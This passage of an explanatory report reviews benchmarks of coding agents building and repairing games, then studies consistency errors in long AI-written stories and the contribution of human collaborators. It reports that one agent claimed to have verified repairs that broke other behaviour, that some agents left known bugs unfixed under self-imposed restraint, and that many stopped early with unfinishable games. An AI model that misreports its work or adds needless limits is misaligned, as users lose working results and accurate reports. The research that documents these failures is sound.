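Willison, Corwin and Sansbury all describe their own projects, and none reports what share of changes broke something. People are also less likely to blog about projects that failed after two months. These accounts are good evidence that agents can keep a game running and growing for months when people or automatic systems catch their mistakes, but they don't show how long a game would last without that help.

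## Can agents tell when a game is broken or unfinished?

Agents can repair most of the faults in a game when someone lists them, but many miss faults that nobody mentions. Agents also tend to stop before their time runs out, having barely played the game they built. This is partly habit, because three models built much better games when told to play each part, compare it with the request and repair it.

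### Listed and hidden bugs

Chen and colleagues measured the difference in GameFix, the part of GameXpert-Bench that tests repairs. They began with 50 levels from browser games. A game designer and an AI researcher had approved each level after more than 24 hours of review. None of the levels is on the internet. In a pilot with 50 open-source games, models showed signs of remembering the original code.

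The researchers then added 19 to 27 bugs to every level. Most of the bugs change one or two lines of code, and their effects often appear only during play. Examples include reversed controls, an obstacle that nobody can pass, and a character that moves at an unplayable speed.

Each agent receives every level twice, with a different request each time. One request lists all the bugs. The other lists only matters of presentation and taste, with a note that more strange behaviour remains for the agent to find. All the bugs count towards the score in both cases.

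A program then plays the repaired level with simulated input. It counts a bug as fixed if the broken behaviour works again and related behaviour still works. The agent doesn't have to restore the original number exactly. If a bug made a character's jump too low, for example, any height within an accepted range will do.

When the request listed every bug, the 17 combinations of model and harness scored within about 13 points of each other. When it left most of them out, the range widened to about 38 points. The main measure, called Strict, rewards agents for fixing nearly everything:

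Strict = (S₉₀ + S₉₁ + … + S₁₀₀) / 11

Here S₉₀ is the percentage of tasks in which the agent fixed at least 90% of the bugs, S₉₁ is the percentage in which it fixed at least 91%, and so on up to S₁₀₀. A level with 22 bugs earns full credit if the agent fixes them all. If the agent misses one, it has fixed 95.5% and earns 6/11 of the credit. If it misses two, it earns only 1/11.

| Model and harness | Strict | Tasks with every bug fixed | Drop in average score when most bugs were hidden |
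|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 39.0 | 22.3% | 7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 33.7 | 18.0% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 29.1 | 17.0% | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 18.0 | 7.0% | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Code | 15.2 | 5.0% | 13.6 |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 14.0 | 5.0% | 19.6 |
| GLM 5.2, Claude Code | 13.4 | 5.3% | 20.2 |
| Hy3, Claude Code | 6.0 | 1.3% | 32.8 |

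The first two columns of scores cover both kinds of request. Claude Opus 5 scored only slightly lower when it had to find the bugs itself, and it fixed at least 90% of them in 68.3% of tasks. However, it left at least one bug in more than three quarters of tasks, and even a single bug, though it may be trivial, may also stop every player from progressing.

GameFix is easier than ordinary development in one respect, because the agent is told that the game has bugs, while an agent that has just finished its own game is not. DeepSeek V4 Flash called one job a "find the sabotage" task. GameFix is harder in other respects, because the agent has to work with code it didn't write and faces two dozen bugs at once, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is rare in real games.

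### Bugs that agents found and left alone

An agent can leave a hidden bug unfixed because it never finds the bug, or because it finds it and decides not to touch it. Hy3 mostly failed to find the bugs. Its score on one level fell from 96.2 with the full list of faults to 34.6 without it, because it didn't search much beyond the faults named in the request.

Claude Opus 4.8 often had the second problem. On one level, it found about as many of the faults as before but dismissed some as deliberate design choices, and its score fell from 100 to 59.3. On another level, GLM 5.2 noticed that a whole part of the enemy code did nothing, but left it alone because repairing it would go beyond "minimal changes". Its score fell from 100 to 26.9.

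Such caution was a mistake in GameFix, where the user had asked the agent to find and fix other faults, but it would sometimes be right in a real project. A slow enemy may be a bug, or the designer may want players to outrun it, so an agent that "fixes" it without asking could spoil the level. A clear design document and permission to repair anything that contradicts it would help an agent like Claude Opus 4.8 more than they would help Hy3, which first has to search more widely.

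Chen and colleagues examined the logs of seven models and named the main cause of each model's drop, but they don't report what share of the missed bugs each cause explains. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after dealing with the faults mentioned in the request. Kimi K3 missed hidden bugs and was unreliable at checking its own repairs.

Agents need to check their repairs because a repair can break something else. On one level, Hy3 reported that it had verified its work. It had fixed 13 symptoms but broken related behaviour in 12 of those cases, so it received credit for only one bug out of 22.

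The agents also had to work out the correct values, because they had no working copy of the game. Claude Opus 5 often found them in the rest of the code. In one case, it chose how much to slow a character down by matching the character's top speed to a speed defined elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Flash more often chose values that would make the game playable. This is sensible when the code offers no clue, but the values often differed from the originals.

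### Finding bugs by playing

Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, tested bug finding without repair. Their 30 small games contain 124 bugs that professional testers confirmed. The agent plays through commands and text descriptions instead of a screen. Before each action it predicts what should happen, and if something else happens it tries to reproduce the problem before reporting it. The score is the share of known bugs that the agent reports:

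recall = known bugs found / all known bugs

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, found 48.39%, or 60 of the 124.

Jiang and colleagues sort the bugs by what a tester must do to notice them. Some are visible in a single observation, such as a description that contradicts itself. Others require a short series of actions and some knowledge of the rules. The hardest appear only when the tester compares moments that are far apart. The save fault in the hypothetical platformer is a small example of the last kind, because a tester has to remember how many dash charges the character had before saving.

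The 48% figure may overstate how well agents find bugs. The list of known bugs began with reports from an agent's test runs, which people then checked, so it may omit bugs that agents are bad at noticing. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so an agent that reported every odd event as a bug could score well while wasting developers' time. However, Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and the GameFix results suggest that later models search better.

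Playing is a slow way to test one rule, especially for an agent that plays badly. If it never reaches the boss, it can't tell whether the boss fight works. Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *GameGen-Verifier*, avoid this by starting each test at the relevant moment. They write a check as

(P, a, Q)

where P is the starting situation, a is a short series of actions, and Q is the result that should follow. For the ten-tile chasm in the platformer, P puts the character at the edge with two charges, a is a jump followed by two dashes, and Q is a safe landing with no charges left. An agent reads the game's code to find out where it stores these values, and the system sets them in the running game. After the actions, a model that can read images judges the result, with help from automatic tests where the code gives an exact answer.

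On 100 browser games, this method agreed with human judgments in up to 92.2% of cases. An agent that had to reach each situation by playing the game agreed in 58.8% and took up to 16.6 times as long. Much of the apparent difficulty of judging a game therefore comes from the difficulty of playing it.

The method can confirm that a character with two charges clears the chasm, but not that a player can get there with two charges. If the designer has placed too few crystals on the way, every individual check may pass in a level that nobody can finish. Jia and colleagues therefore treat a pass as the absence of any observed violation, not as proof that the game is correct. A developer still needs a playthrough from the beginning to find out whether the parts work together.

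### Stopping before the game is finished

In CEGame-Bench, about nine in ten runs ended before the one-hour limit, but the automatic player reached the game's ending in only 16% of all runs. So roughly 74% or more of runs must have stopped early with a game the player couldn't complete.

Dong and colleagues also recorded how the agents spent their steps. "Playing" means launching the game or sending it input. "Viewing" means the model receives an image of the game, so a screenshot that the agent saves but never opens doesn't count.

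| Model and harness | Building and testing code | Playing | Viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 17.4% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex | 8.9% | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 19.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 22.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek's own harness | 6.3% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 7.5% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

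No configuration spent more than 13.3% of its steps playing or viewing its games, and Kimi K3 delivered every game without doing either.

More play doesn't guarantee a better game. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex had the same play figure, 13.3%, but their average scores differed by 29.9 out of the 90 points not given for presentation. To improve a game by playing it, an agent has to choose useful things to try, recognise faults and repair them. The table only counts steps, so it doesn't measure how well the agents did this.

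The runs that reached the limit averaged 16.3 of the 90 points, and most of them had stalled or were looping. Every game whose runs averaged more than 200 steps scored below 40.

It isn't clear whether the agents believed their games were complete. An agent may stop because it has overlooked a fault or because it considers the game good enough. The instructions may also have encouraged agents to finish early, because they warned that the system would end the run at the deadline with no extension. The project came with two to four quick tests that checked whether it built, opened and could report its state. The instructions said that passing these tests didn't certify the game, but an agent could still have used a pass as a reason to stop.

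Agents can also overlook parts of a job that don't affect how the game plays. In the Godot test by Luo and colleagues, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero on five tasks because it left out the required demonstrations, even though its games built correctly.

### Engines that report mistakes before play

An agent that rarely plays its game depends on the engine to report mistakes. Unity and Unreal Engine report many before the game runs. They compile the code, which exposes misspelled names and values of the wrong type, and check whether scenes refer to things that exist. Godot and Defold check less, so many script errors appear only when the game runs. Roblox Studio is in between, because its editor also analyses scripts.

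Dong and colleagues tested the effect of the engine by having agents build the same games on two engines. They paired Unity and Unreal Engine with each of the other three engines. For each pair, they took the five hardest games from each engine and had five configurations build them from scratch on the other, with the same design document and scoring. The table shows how many more points, out of 90, the games earned on Unity or Unreal Engine than on the other engine.

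| | Compared with Defold | Compared with Godot | Compared with Roblox Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | +11.6 | +10.4 | −4.3 |
| Unreal Engine | +21.2 | +21.5 | +8.5 |

Unity and Unreal Engine did better in five of the six comparisons. Their advantage was largest over the two engines that check for errors least, which fits the idea that early error messages help.

Kimi K3's scores in the main test are another clue. It earned 55.7 points on Unity and 5.8 on Defold, where none of its games worked. That gap of 49.9 points is much larger than those of the other configurations, which ranged from 6.5 to 21.7. The test used different games for each engine, but every agent got the same ones, so the games can't easily explain why Kimi K3's gap was so much larger. An agent that never runs its game can't discover an error that the engine doesn't report.

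The experiment can't prove that the checks caused the difference, because changing the engine also changes the programming language, manual and tools. Models may know Unity's language better, for example. The effect also varied a great deal. When *Coolant Cargo* moved from Roblox Studio to Unreal Engine, GPT-6 Astra gained 7.0 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in its own harness, gained 77.9.

The checks also take time. Unreal Engine has to compile and import the project before each test. In Unreal Engine, one configuration averaged 295 steps per game, and another averaged 65 million tokens per game. Using Godot avoids most of this overhead, but the agent then has to play the game to find errors that Unreal Engine would have reported.

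### Checks on code and checks on the running game

Even a strict compiler can't check whether a game looks right. A type check can find code that treats a word as a number. A unit test, which runs one small piece of code by itself, can confirm that dashing uses up a charge. Both will still pass if the camera is stuck inside a wall and the player sees only bricks.

Bai and colleagues counted the debugging commands that agents ran in 3D GameDev Arena and sorted them into three groups.

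| Model | Debugging commands per game (median) | Type checks and unit tests | Full builds and their tests | Browser tests | Functional score | Player votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 103 | 8.4% | 83.3% | 8.1% | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 11.2% | 76.8% | 11.4% | 59.4 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 159.5 | 63.5% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 59.8 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 103.5 | 63.4% | 15.2% | 21.1% | 51.2 | 35.8 |

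Kimi K3 did the most debugging, but 63.5% of it was type checks and unit tests. The two agents whose games players preferred spent about 90% of their debugging on full builds and browser tests. Bai and colleagues conclude that type checks and unit tests raise functional scores, while testing the running game wins players' votes. A comparison of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits the view that the kind of debugging matters more than the amount. GPT-6.1 Sol ran nearly twice as many debugging commands and did better on the functional tests, but players liked the two agents' games equally.

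The browser column makes the second half of that conclusion less certain. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 devoted a larger share of their debugging to browser tests than the preferred agents did, and probably ran more of them too. Multiplying each agent's share by its average number of debugging commands gives about 28 browser tests per game for Kimi K3 and 25 for GLM-5.3, compared with 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 14 for GPT-6 Astra.

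The preferred agents stood out for their full builds and the tests that came with them. Some of those tests run several parts of the game together, so they could reveal faults that a unit test would miss. But a build can succeed without displaying the game, so the figures are better evidence that the agents tested the assembled game than that they looked at it in a browser. Both preferred agents used Codex, so the harness may explain their testing habits.

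Better evidence that looking at the screen helps comes from individual cases and from Chi and colleagues' Godot tasks, which GPT-5.4 solved more often when it had images. In one case, from Luo and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.6 built a small strategy game whose code ran without trouble. When the agent looked at the screen, it found that units were misaligned with the grid and the selected unit had no highlight. It fixed both problems, adjusted the turn indicator, and checked the screen again.

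However, how often an agent inspects the screen is a poor predictor of its score. Kimi K2.6 did so an average of 21.4 times per game, Claude Opus 4.7 13.9 times, and GPT-5.5 only 1.9 times. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 finished with almost the same score, about ten points ahead of Kimi K2.6. The total number of tool calls is an even poorer predictor. MiMo-V2.5-Pro made a median of 128 calls per game, and the correlation between its number of calls and its score was only 0.016.

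One look is sometimes enough, as it would have been for the blank screen that MiniMax-M3's missing tag produced.

### A routine for playing and repairing

Dong and colleagues used what they learned about these failures to write Game Completion Boost, a set of general instructions for a coding agent, along with small helper programs that track the agent's tests. The agent works through the following steps.

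1. It turns the design document into a list of checkpoints. Each one names a requirement, the input that will test it, the files involved, and anything that has to work first. In a game with a dash, the checkpoint for the charge counter would depend on the checkpoint for the dash itself.
2. It launches the game early and tests the checkpoints with the player's own controls. The helper suggests which one to try next and puts known failures first.
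3. For anything the player should see, it compares images from before and after the input with the game's internal state. If the state records one remaining charge and the screen shows two, the checkpoint fails.
4. Before a repair, the helper saves a copy of the project and protects every checkpoint that has already passed. After the repair, it cancels all results that depend on the changed files, and the agent plays those parts again. A change to a shared file cancels everything.
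5. The agent keeps the repair only if the faulty checkpoint and all the protected ones now pass. If any of them fails, the helper restores the saved copy. The agent writes down what went wrong, and the helper rejects an attempt to try the same idea again.
6. At the end, the agent plays the whole game through. If the design document requires saved progress, it also closes the game and opens it again.

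The fourth and fifth steps screen out repairs that fix one symptom but break something else, which is the kind of damage Hy3 did in GameFix.

Dong and colleagues tried the routine with three models in Codex on 15 of the harder games, three per engine. The agents had the same tools as before, including those for viewing images, and the same hour, which had to cover all the testing and restoring.

| Model | Ordinary run | With Game Completion Boost | Gain |
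|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.6 | 71.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0 | 41.1 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.7 | 34.0 | 24.3 |

The scores are again out of 90. The "ordinary run" for each game is the best of the model's three runs in the main test. This makes the routine's gains more convincing, because a comparison with an average run would probably have shown larger ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which already made the best games of the three models, improved most in restarts, saving and movement between levels. The other two improved most by leaving out less content and making fewer errors in the rules. For them, the list of requirements may have helped as much as the playtesting, since an agent that goes through a design document line by line is less likely to leave out a level. The experiment tested the routine as a whole, so it's unclear which step helped most.

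The routine may also suit these games better than others, because the same team designed it after studying how agents failed in this benchmark. However, the team chose the 15 games before trying the routine, and its instructions contain nothing about any particular game. Nobody has tested it in a different harness or with GPT-6 Astra. That model may have less to gain, since it already had the highest scores and was among those that played and viewed their games the most.

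The routine gave the agents no extra time and no information about the hidden tests, so they found and repaired the additional faults with abilities they already had. In their ordinary runs, they had stopped while there were still faults they could have fixed. Even with the routine, GPT-5.6 Terra earned only 38% of the points, though this was more than triple its score without it.

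## Do long stories show the same limits?

Language models have many of the same limits when writing long stories as when making games. They change a character's appearance, lose track of dates and leave plot threads open, and they make fewer of these errors when they keep an explicit record of the story so far. But the errors do less damage in a story, because a reader who notices that a scar has moved from one hand to the other can read on, whereas a broken exit in a game can stop every player.

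Like a game, a novel has many parts that must fit together, and its early choices constrain later ones. Developers can catch some errors in a game by compiling it, running it, or writing a test that compares two numbers in its code. But a novel's facts exist only in its sentences, so a person or another model has to read the text and remember enough of it to notice a conflict.

### Kinds of contradiction

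Suppose a model writes a novel about Ines, who rows passengers between two islands.

| Kind of contradiction | Early in the novel | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and details | Ines has a scar on her left hand | The scar is on her right hand |
| Time and plot | Her brother leaves on Friday, two days before the storm | The storm breaks on Saturday |
| Character | She has never learned to read | She reads her brother's letter aloud |
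| Rules of the world | No boat can cross the strait at low tide | She escapes across it at low tide |
| Narration | "Ines rowed home" | "I rowed home" |

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides these five categories into 19 narrower types. A few are gaps rather than contradictions, such as a mystery that the story introduces and never mentions again. Each passage in the table could be good prose, so an editor who read only the later chapter would not notice the contradiction.

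Some apparent contradictions are deliberate. Ines may have lied about being unable to read, or a character may believe something false. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. Leo should still look in the drawer, but a writing system that stores only the key's current location may have him look in the book.

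### Error rates in ConStory-Bench

In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues published ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They took stories from seven public collections and had a language model turn each one into a request. Some requests include only a premise, while others include an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. One request is for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who meets a moose on a late-night delivery.

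OpenAI's o4-mini then checks each story, with separate instructions for each of the five categories. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes the evidence for any contradiction. In one story, a box of donated books is dated 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother donating them in the late 1970s.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main score is a density:

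error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

The table shows some of the results. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
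| Kimi K2 (September version) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.30 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the same number of detected errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. For each model, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length.

The true rates are probably higher, because the checker misses many errors. In a test on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found 550 of the errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). But they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so this doesn't show that the checker is better than a careful editor.

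Most detected errors were in two categories, factual details and time and plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error density was 0.22 in the first and 0.13 in the second, and at most 0.04 in any other category. The checker found 57% to 63% of the planted errors in every category except narration, where it found 35%, so uneven detection explains little of this pattern.

Li, Guo and colleagues also report that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story, 40% to 60% of the way through, but their averages don't support this well. For six of the seven types they list, the contradiction comes 34% to 49% of the way through on average, and the fact it contradicts comes at 20% to 24%. An average near the middle doesn't show a cluster, because errors spread evenly through a story would also average 50%. If two conflicting passages fell at random points, the later one would be about two thirds of the way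 through on average. The detected contradictions come earlier, perhaps because models establish most facts near the start, or because the checker misses more errors late in a text.

The distance between the two passages averaged 31% of the story's length for errors of geography but only 5% for confusions of perspective, such as a switch from "she" to "I". Better memory for distant chapters might prevent some geography errors but would do little to prevent confusions of perspective.

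### Errors and the model's uncertainty

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

Suppose the text so far is "The scar ran across her", and the model gives "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 10%. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If the two words were equally likely, the entropy would be 1 bit, and with four equally likely words it would be 2 bits.

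Li, Guo and colleagues found that two small open models were, on average, less certain of the next token in passages with errors than over whole stories. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, averaged 1.28 bits in the passages with errors and 1.14 bits overall, a difference of 12%. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was 19%.

The researchers suggest that a writing system could check its work whenever entropy is high. That might catch some errors, but it would also raise many false alarms. In fiction, several continuations are often equally good, for instance at the start of a new scene, so entropy can be high without an error. The averages don't show how many uncertain passages contained no error.

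### Checking each scene against a record

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that makes an existing model write one scene at a time and check it against a record of the story. The fixed part of the record contains the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' lasting traits. The other part changes as the story goes on and contains events, relationships, times, each character's current situation and unresolved plot threads.

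Before each scene, ConWriter lists what must already be true, what must be true afterwards, and what must not happen. For example, if Ines rows a doctor to the south island, both must start on the north island at high tide and end up on the south island, and Ines must not read the doctor's papers on the way. The model writes the scene, and the system compares it with the lists. If something is wrong, the model rewrites the faulty sentences instead of the whole scene. Only an accepted scene can change the record, so a rejected mistake doesn't become a fact that later scenes rely on. The system also allows more checking and repair for scenes where the model seems uncertain.

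The researchers tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench requests at three minimum lengths. Each cell shows the error density without ConWriter and then with it.

| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 → 0.04 | 0.41 → 0.07 | 0.33 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 → 0.13 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 → 0 | 0.25 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.03 |

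With ConWriter, error density fell by 51% to 87% in every case where there were errors to remove, but some of these percentages are based on very few errors. For GPT-5.4-nano at 12,000 words, the densities work out to two detected errors in 20 stories without ConWriter and one with it.

On five of the requests, checking also made ConWriter use about three times as many tokens as ordinary writing with Qwen3.5-Plus and about 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. ConWriter didn't work reliably with GPT-5 on the longer stories. After many reports of violations, the model sometimes failed to correct the errors, or corrected them but missed the required length.

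Longer stories did not always have more errors per word. Without ConWriter, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's error rate fell from 1.07 per 10,000 words in 3,000-word stories to 0.66 in 12,000-word stories. The rate can fall even as the total number of errors rises. For example, one error in 3,000 words is a rate of 3.3, while two in 12,000 words is a rate of 1.7. Li, Yang and colleagues treat length as a general risk, and they note that their small sample and differences between models also affect the trend.

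### Stories as long as a novel

The checker could explain part of that trend. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked a model to list the contradictions in complete stories by an earlier version of their own system. It listed an average of 3.7 per 20,000-word story and 9.3 per 100,000-word story. The longer stories had about half as many listed errors per word, but Wan and Chen attribute this apparent improvement to the checker, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text.

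They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words. To check that it could still detect conflicts with the beginning, they planted 120 pairs of conflicting statements. The judge reported all of them, including pairs about 100,000 words apart, though the planted conflicts were more obvious than most natural ones.

With this method, they compared two ways of remembering a story. In the first, the model rewrites a summary after every chapter, much as an agent does when it repeatedly compacts its context. In the second, called NSTAgent, the model keeps separate entries for past events, each character's current state, and unresolved plot points, such as a clue that needs an explanation. It can also search and reread earlier chapters. Both methods use the same outline. The table shows reported contradictions per 10,000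 words.

| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

These figures are far higher than ConStory-Bench's, but that doesn't mean newer models write worse stories. ConStory-Bench's published code counts each type of error at most once per story, while this table counts every reported contradiction. Wan and Chen's judge also searches more thoroughly and raises more false alarms. When they inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements, it reported six as contradictions of the type being tested. It also tended to report one planted contradiction under several types. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two methods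 than for estimating how many mistakes a novel contains. Neither *Lost in Stories* nor *ConWriter* gives a comparable figure for published novels, which also contain mistakes.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary worked about as well as the structured record in 10,000-word stories, but worse in longer ones. The record helped most with exact details. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's longest stories, it halved contradictions in characters' memories and appearance and cut confusions over names by three quarters. It helped less with abandoned plot threads, which were almost as common in GPT-5.6 Luna's longest stories with an explicit list of unkept promises as without one (1.90 versus 1.94).

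At 20,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's density rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record, and to 9.8 without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters.

Early systems such as Re3 and Dramatron, both from 2022, tried to keep a long text coherent by planning it before writing it. Wan and Chen point out that a fixed outline can't account for details that the model adds later. For example, an outline might include only that Ines rows the doctor across the strait. If the model then gives one of them a scar on one hand, the outline won't help it keep the scar on the same hand in later scenes.

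### What readers say

A story can be free of contradictions and still be dull, and automatic scores don't measure its quality well. Wan and Chen's judge gave both methods between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 for writing quality at every length. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), model judges' rankings of writing systems match human rankings well, but their judgments of individual stories match human judgments only weakly or moderately.

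The closest counterpart to the game experiments is *AutoFiction*, a workshop paper about a website with 41 books written by coding agents. According to the project's repository, *Autofiction*, Claude Code or Codex does every job, from the premise and outline to drafting, checking across chapters and revision. Readers found interesting ideas and descriptions in the books, but also found that they often failed in long-range coherence and prose quality, with repeated concepts, distracting details and weak dialogue. The books are clearly labeled as AI-written, which may have influenced the readers, and the paper's abstract doesn't show how common each complaint was.

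Readers also disagree with each other. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated ten books averaging 49,000 words, each written by a different model. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to differences in taste and to the books' length, which made the stories hard to follow.

A model can write good prose and still fail to keep a long story consistent. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a small model trained to write books. The model beat much larger ones on the researchers' tests of writing quality, but in later stages it followed the original request and its own plan less closely, and the books became less consistent.

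Style is easier to judge because a short excerpt is enough. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred excerpts by people to those by models that had only received a prompt. The 516 general readers preferred the models' excerpts for writing quality. The experts also preferred the models' excerpts after the models were trained on an author's books, according to the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). In the interview, one of the researchers calls coherence across a whole book the bigger challenge and expects models to imitate a voice well before they can write a strong novel without guidance.

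The evidence on originality comes from short fiction. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because Its Stupid and Bad* reports on an analysis of more than 50,000 machine-written stories, which over-explained their themes, favoured tidy, single-track plots, and resembled each other more than human stories did. A consistency checker would not catch these flaws because none of them is a contradiction.

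*The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) offers a reason why long plots are difficult. A good turn in a story surprises the reader but seems inevitable afterwards, and a model that fixes each word before writing the next has trouble achieving both. Revision should help, because an agent that has written the ending can go back and plant a clue in the second chapter, but the opportunity to revise was not enough for AutoFiction. Its agents revised their books, and readers still complained about coherence.

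### How far the comparison with games goes

Writing systems do better when they keep exact facts outside the summary, reread earlier work, and check each change before building on it. Similar measures helped coding agents in the experiments by Woolford and Suzuki and by Dong and colleagues. The memory system can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. With GPT-5 as the writer, *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* reports error densities from 0.19 with its own memory system to 1.13 with another.

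The arithmetic of small errors applies less well to novels, because their errors mostly add up instead of blocking what follows. A reader can finish a novel that contains dozens of contradictions, though the contradictions may make it worse.

Code also has an advantage over prose because the parts of a game can all read a number from one shared file. In a novel, the model has to write each mention of a character's scar separately, and it could put the scar on the wrong hand in any of them. ConWriter and NSTAgent try to supply a shared store of facts, but a model has to fill it by reading the prose, so the store can also be wrong.

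## What do people add, and how much checking must they do?

People still choose what game to make, judge whether it is enjoyable, notice faults that agents miss and decide when to stop. Experiments support some of these contributions better than others, and many of the experiments used models that are now old. How much checking people must do depends on the project. Someone making a small game for friends may only need to play it, but on a large, established project, reviewing the agent's work can take up much of the time the team saves by using it.

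### Games built by engineers and agents together

The closest comparison comes from CEGame-Bench, the October test with fifteen-section design documents, for which Dong and colleagues had engineers build a reference version of each of the 50 games. The engineers started from the same empty projects as the autonomous agents, worked with coding agents, and spent 6 to 14 hours on each game. Their games averaged 96.4 out of 100, compared with 71.4 for GPT-6 Astra, the best autonomous configuration. All 50 of the engineers' games counted as fully solved, but only 4% of the autonomous runs did.

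A small part of the gap comes from the presentation score. A model awards it by comparing pictures of each game with pictures of the reference, which favored the references because they were compared with themselves. Without presentation, the averages are 87.3 and 65.0 out of 90, still a large gap.

Selection is a bigger problem, because Dong and colleagues released a task only if its reference scored at least 90. They rewrote and retested several tasks that missed this or another threshold. The average for the released references therefore had to be between 90 and 100. The agents, however, delivered each game without seeing a score, and their failures counted toward their average.

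The engineers also had more time than the autonomous agents. Dong and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the gap, because about nine in ten autonomous runs ended before their one-hour limit. That is a good reason to doubt that the agents ran out of time, but the engineers may have used their extra hours to play the game, find faults and send the agent back to work, so the effects of their time and skill are hard to separate. The experiment also didn't test engineers working without agents. It shows that people and agents can build these games together, but not which human contribution made the difference.

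*VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study with a better control. Thirteen computer science undergraduates made 22 browser games with Aider, an open-source coding agent, using an average of about 13 prompts per game. For comparison, the researchers had the agent work alone, first from a single prompt and then with seven more prompts taken from its own suggestions for improvement.

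Two of the researchers rated the games from 1 to 5. Most games, including those the agent made alone, got full marks for following the task. On enjoyment, creativity and style, even the lowest-rated student games scored higher than both agent-only versions.

Without the extra prompts, the students' games might have been better just because they had more rounds of work. The control isn't perfect, since seven prompts was the students' median and some students gave many more. The two raters also agreed only modestly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.23). The agent in the platform's pilot study ran on GPT-4.1, and a model from late 2026 would probably suggest better improvements.

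### Choosing what to make

Many game teams write down their main choices as design pillars, a few short principles that every feature should fit. Combat was one of the pillars of *God of War*. *LLMs are the Ideal Candidate for Mixed-Initiative Game Design Pillar Workflows* (Geheeb, Dyrda and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model looks for gaps and contradictions in a team's pillars and rates new ideas against them.

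A researcher and two students used the tool at a 42-hour game jam, an event where teams make a game in a short time. The theme was "This Is Fine", a meme about a character who stays calm in a disaster. The team began with a pillar about sarcastic resilience. The model suggested another about controlled rage, then reported that the two contradicted each other. The team disagreed at first, but after more objections they realised that their ideas were too broad for a weekend. They replaced all the pillars with managing one's composure and comical exaggeration. The model's criticism was useful, but the team chose the solution.

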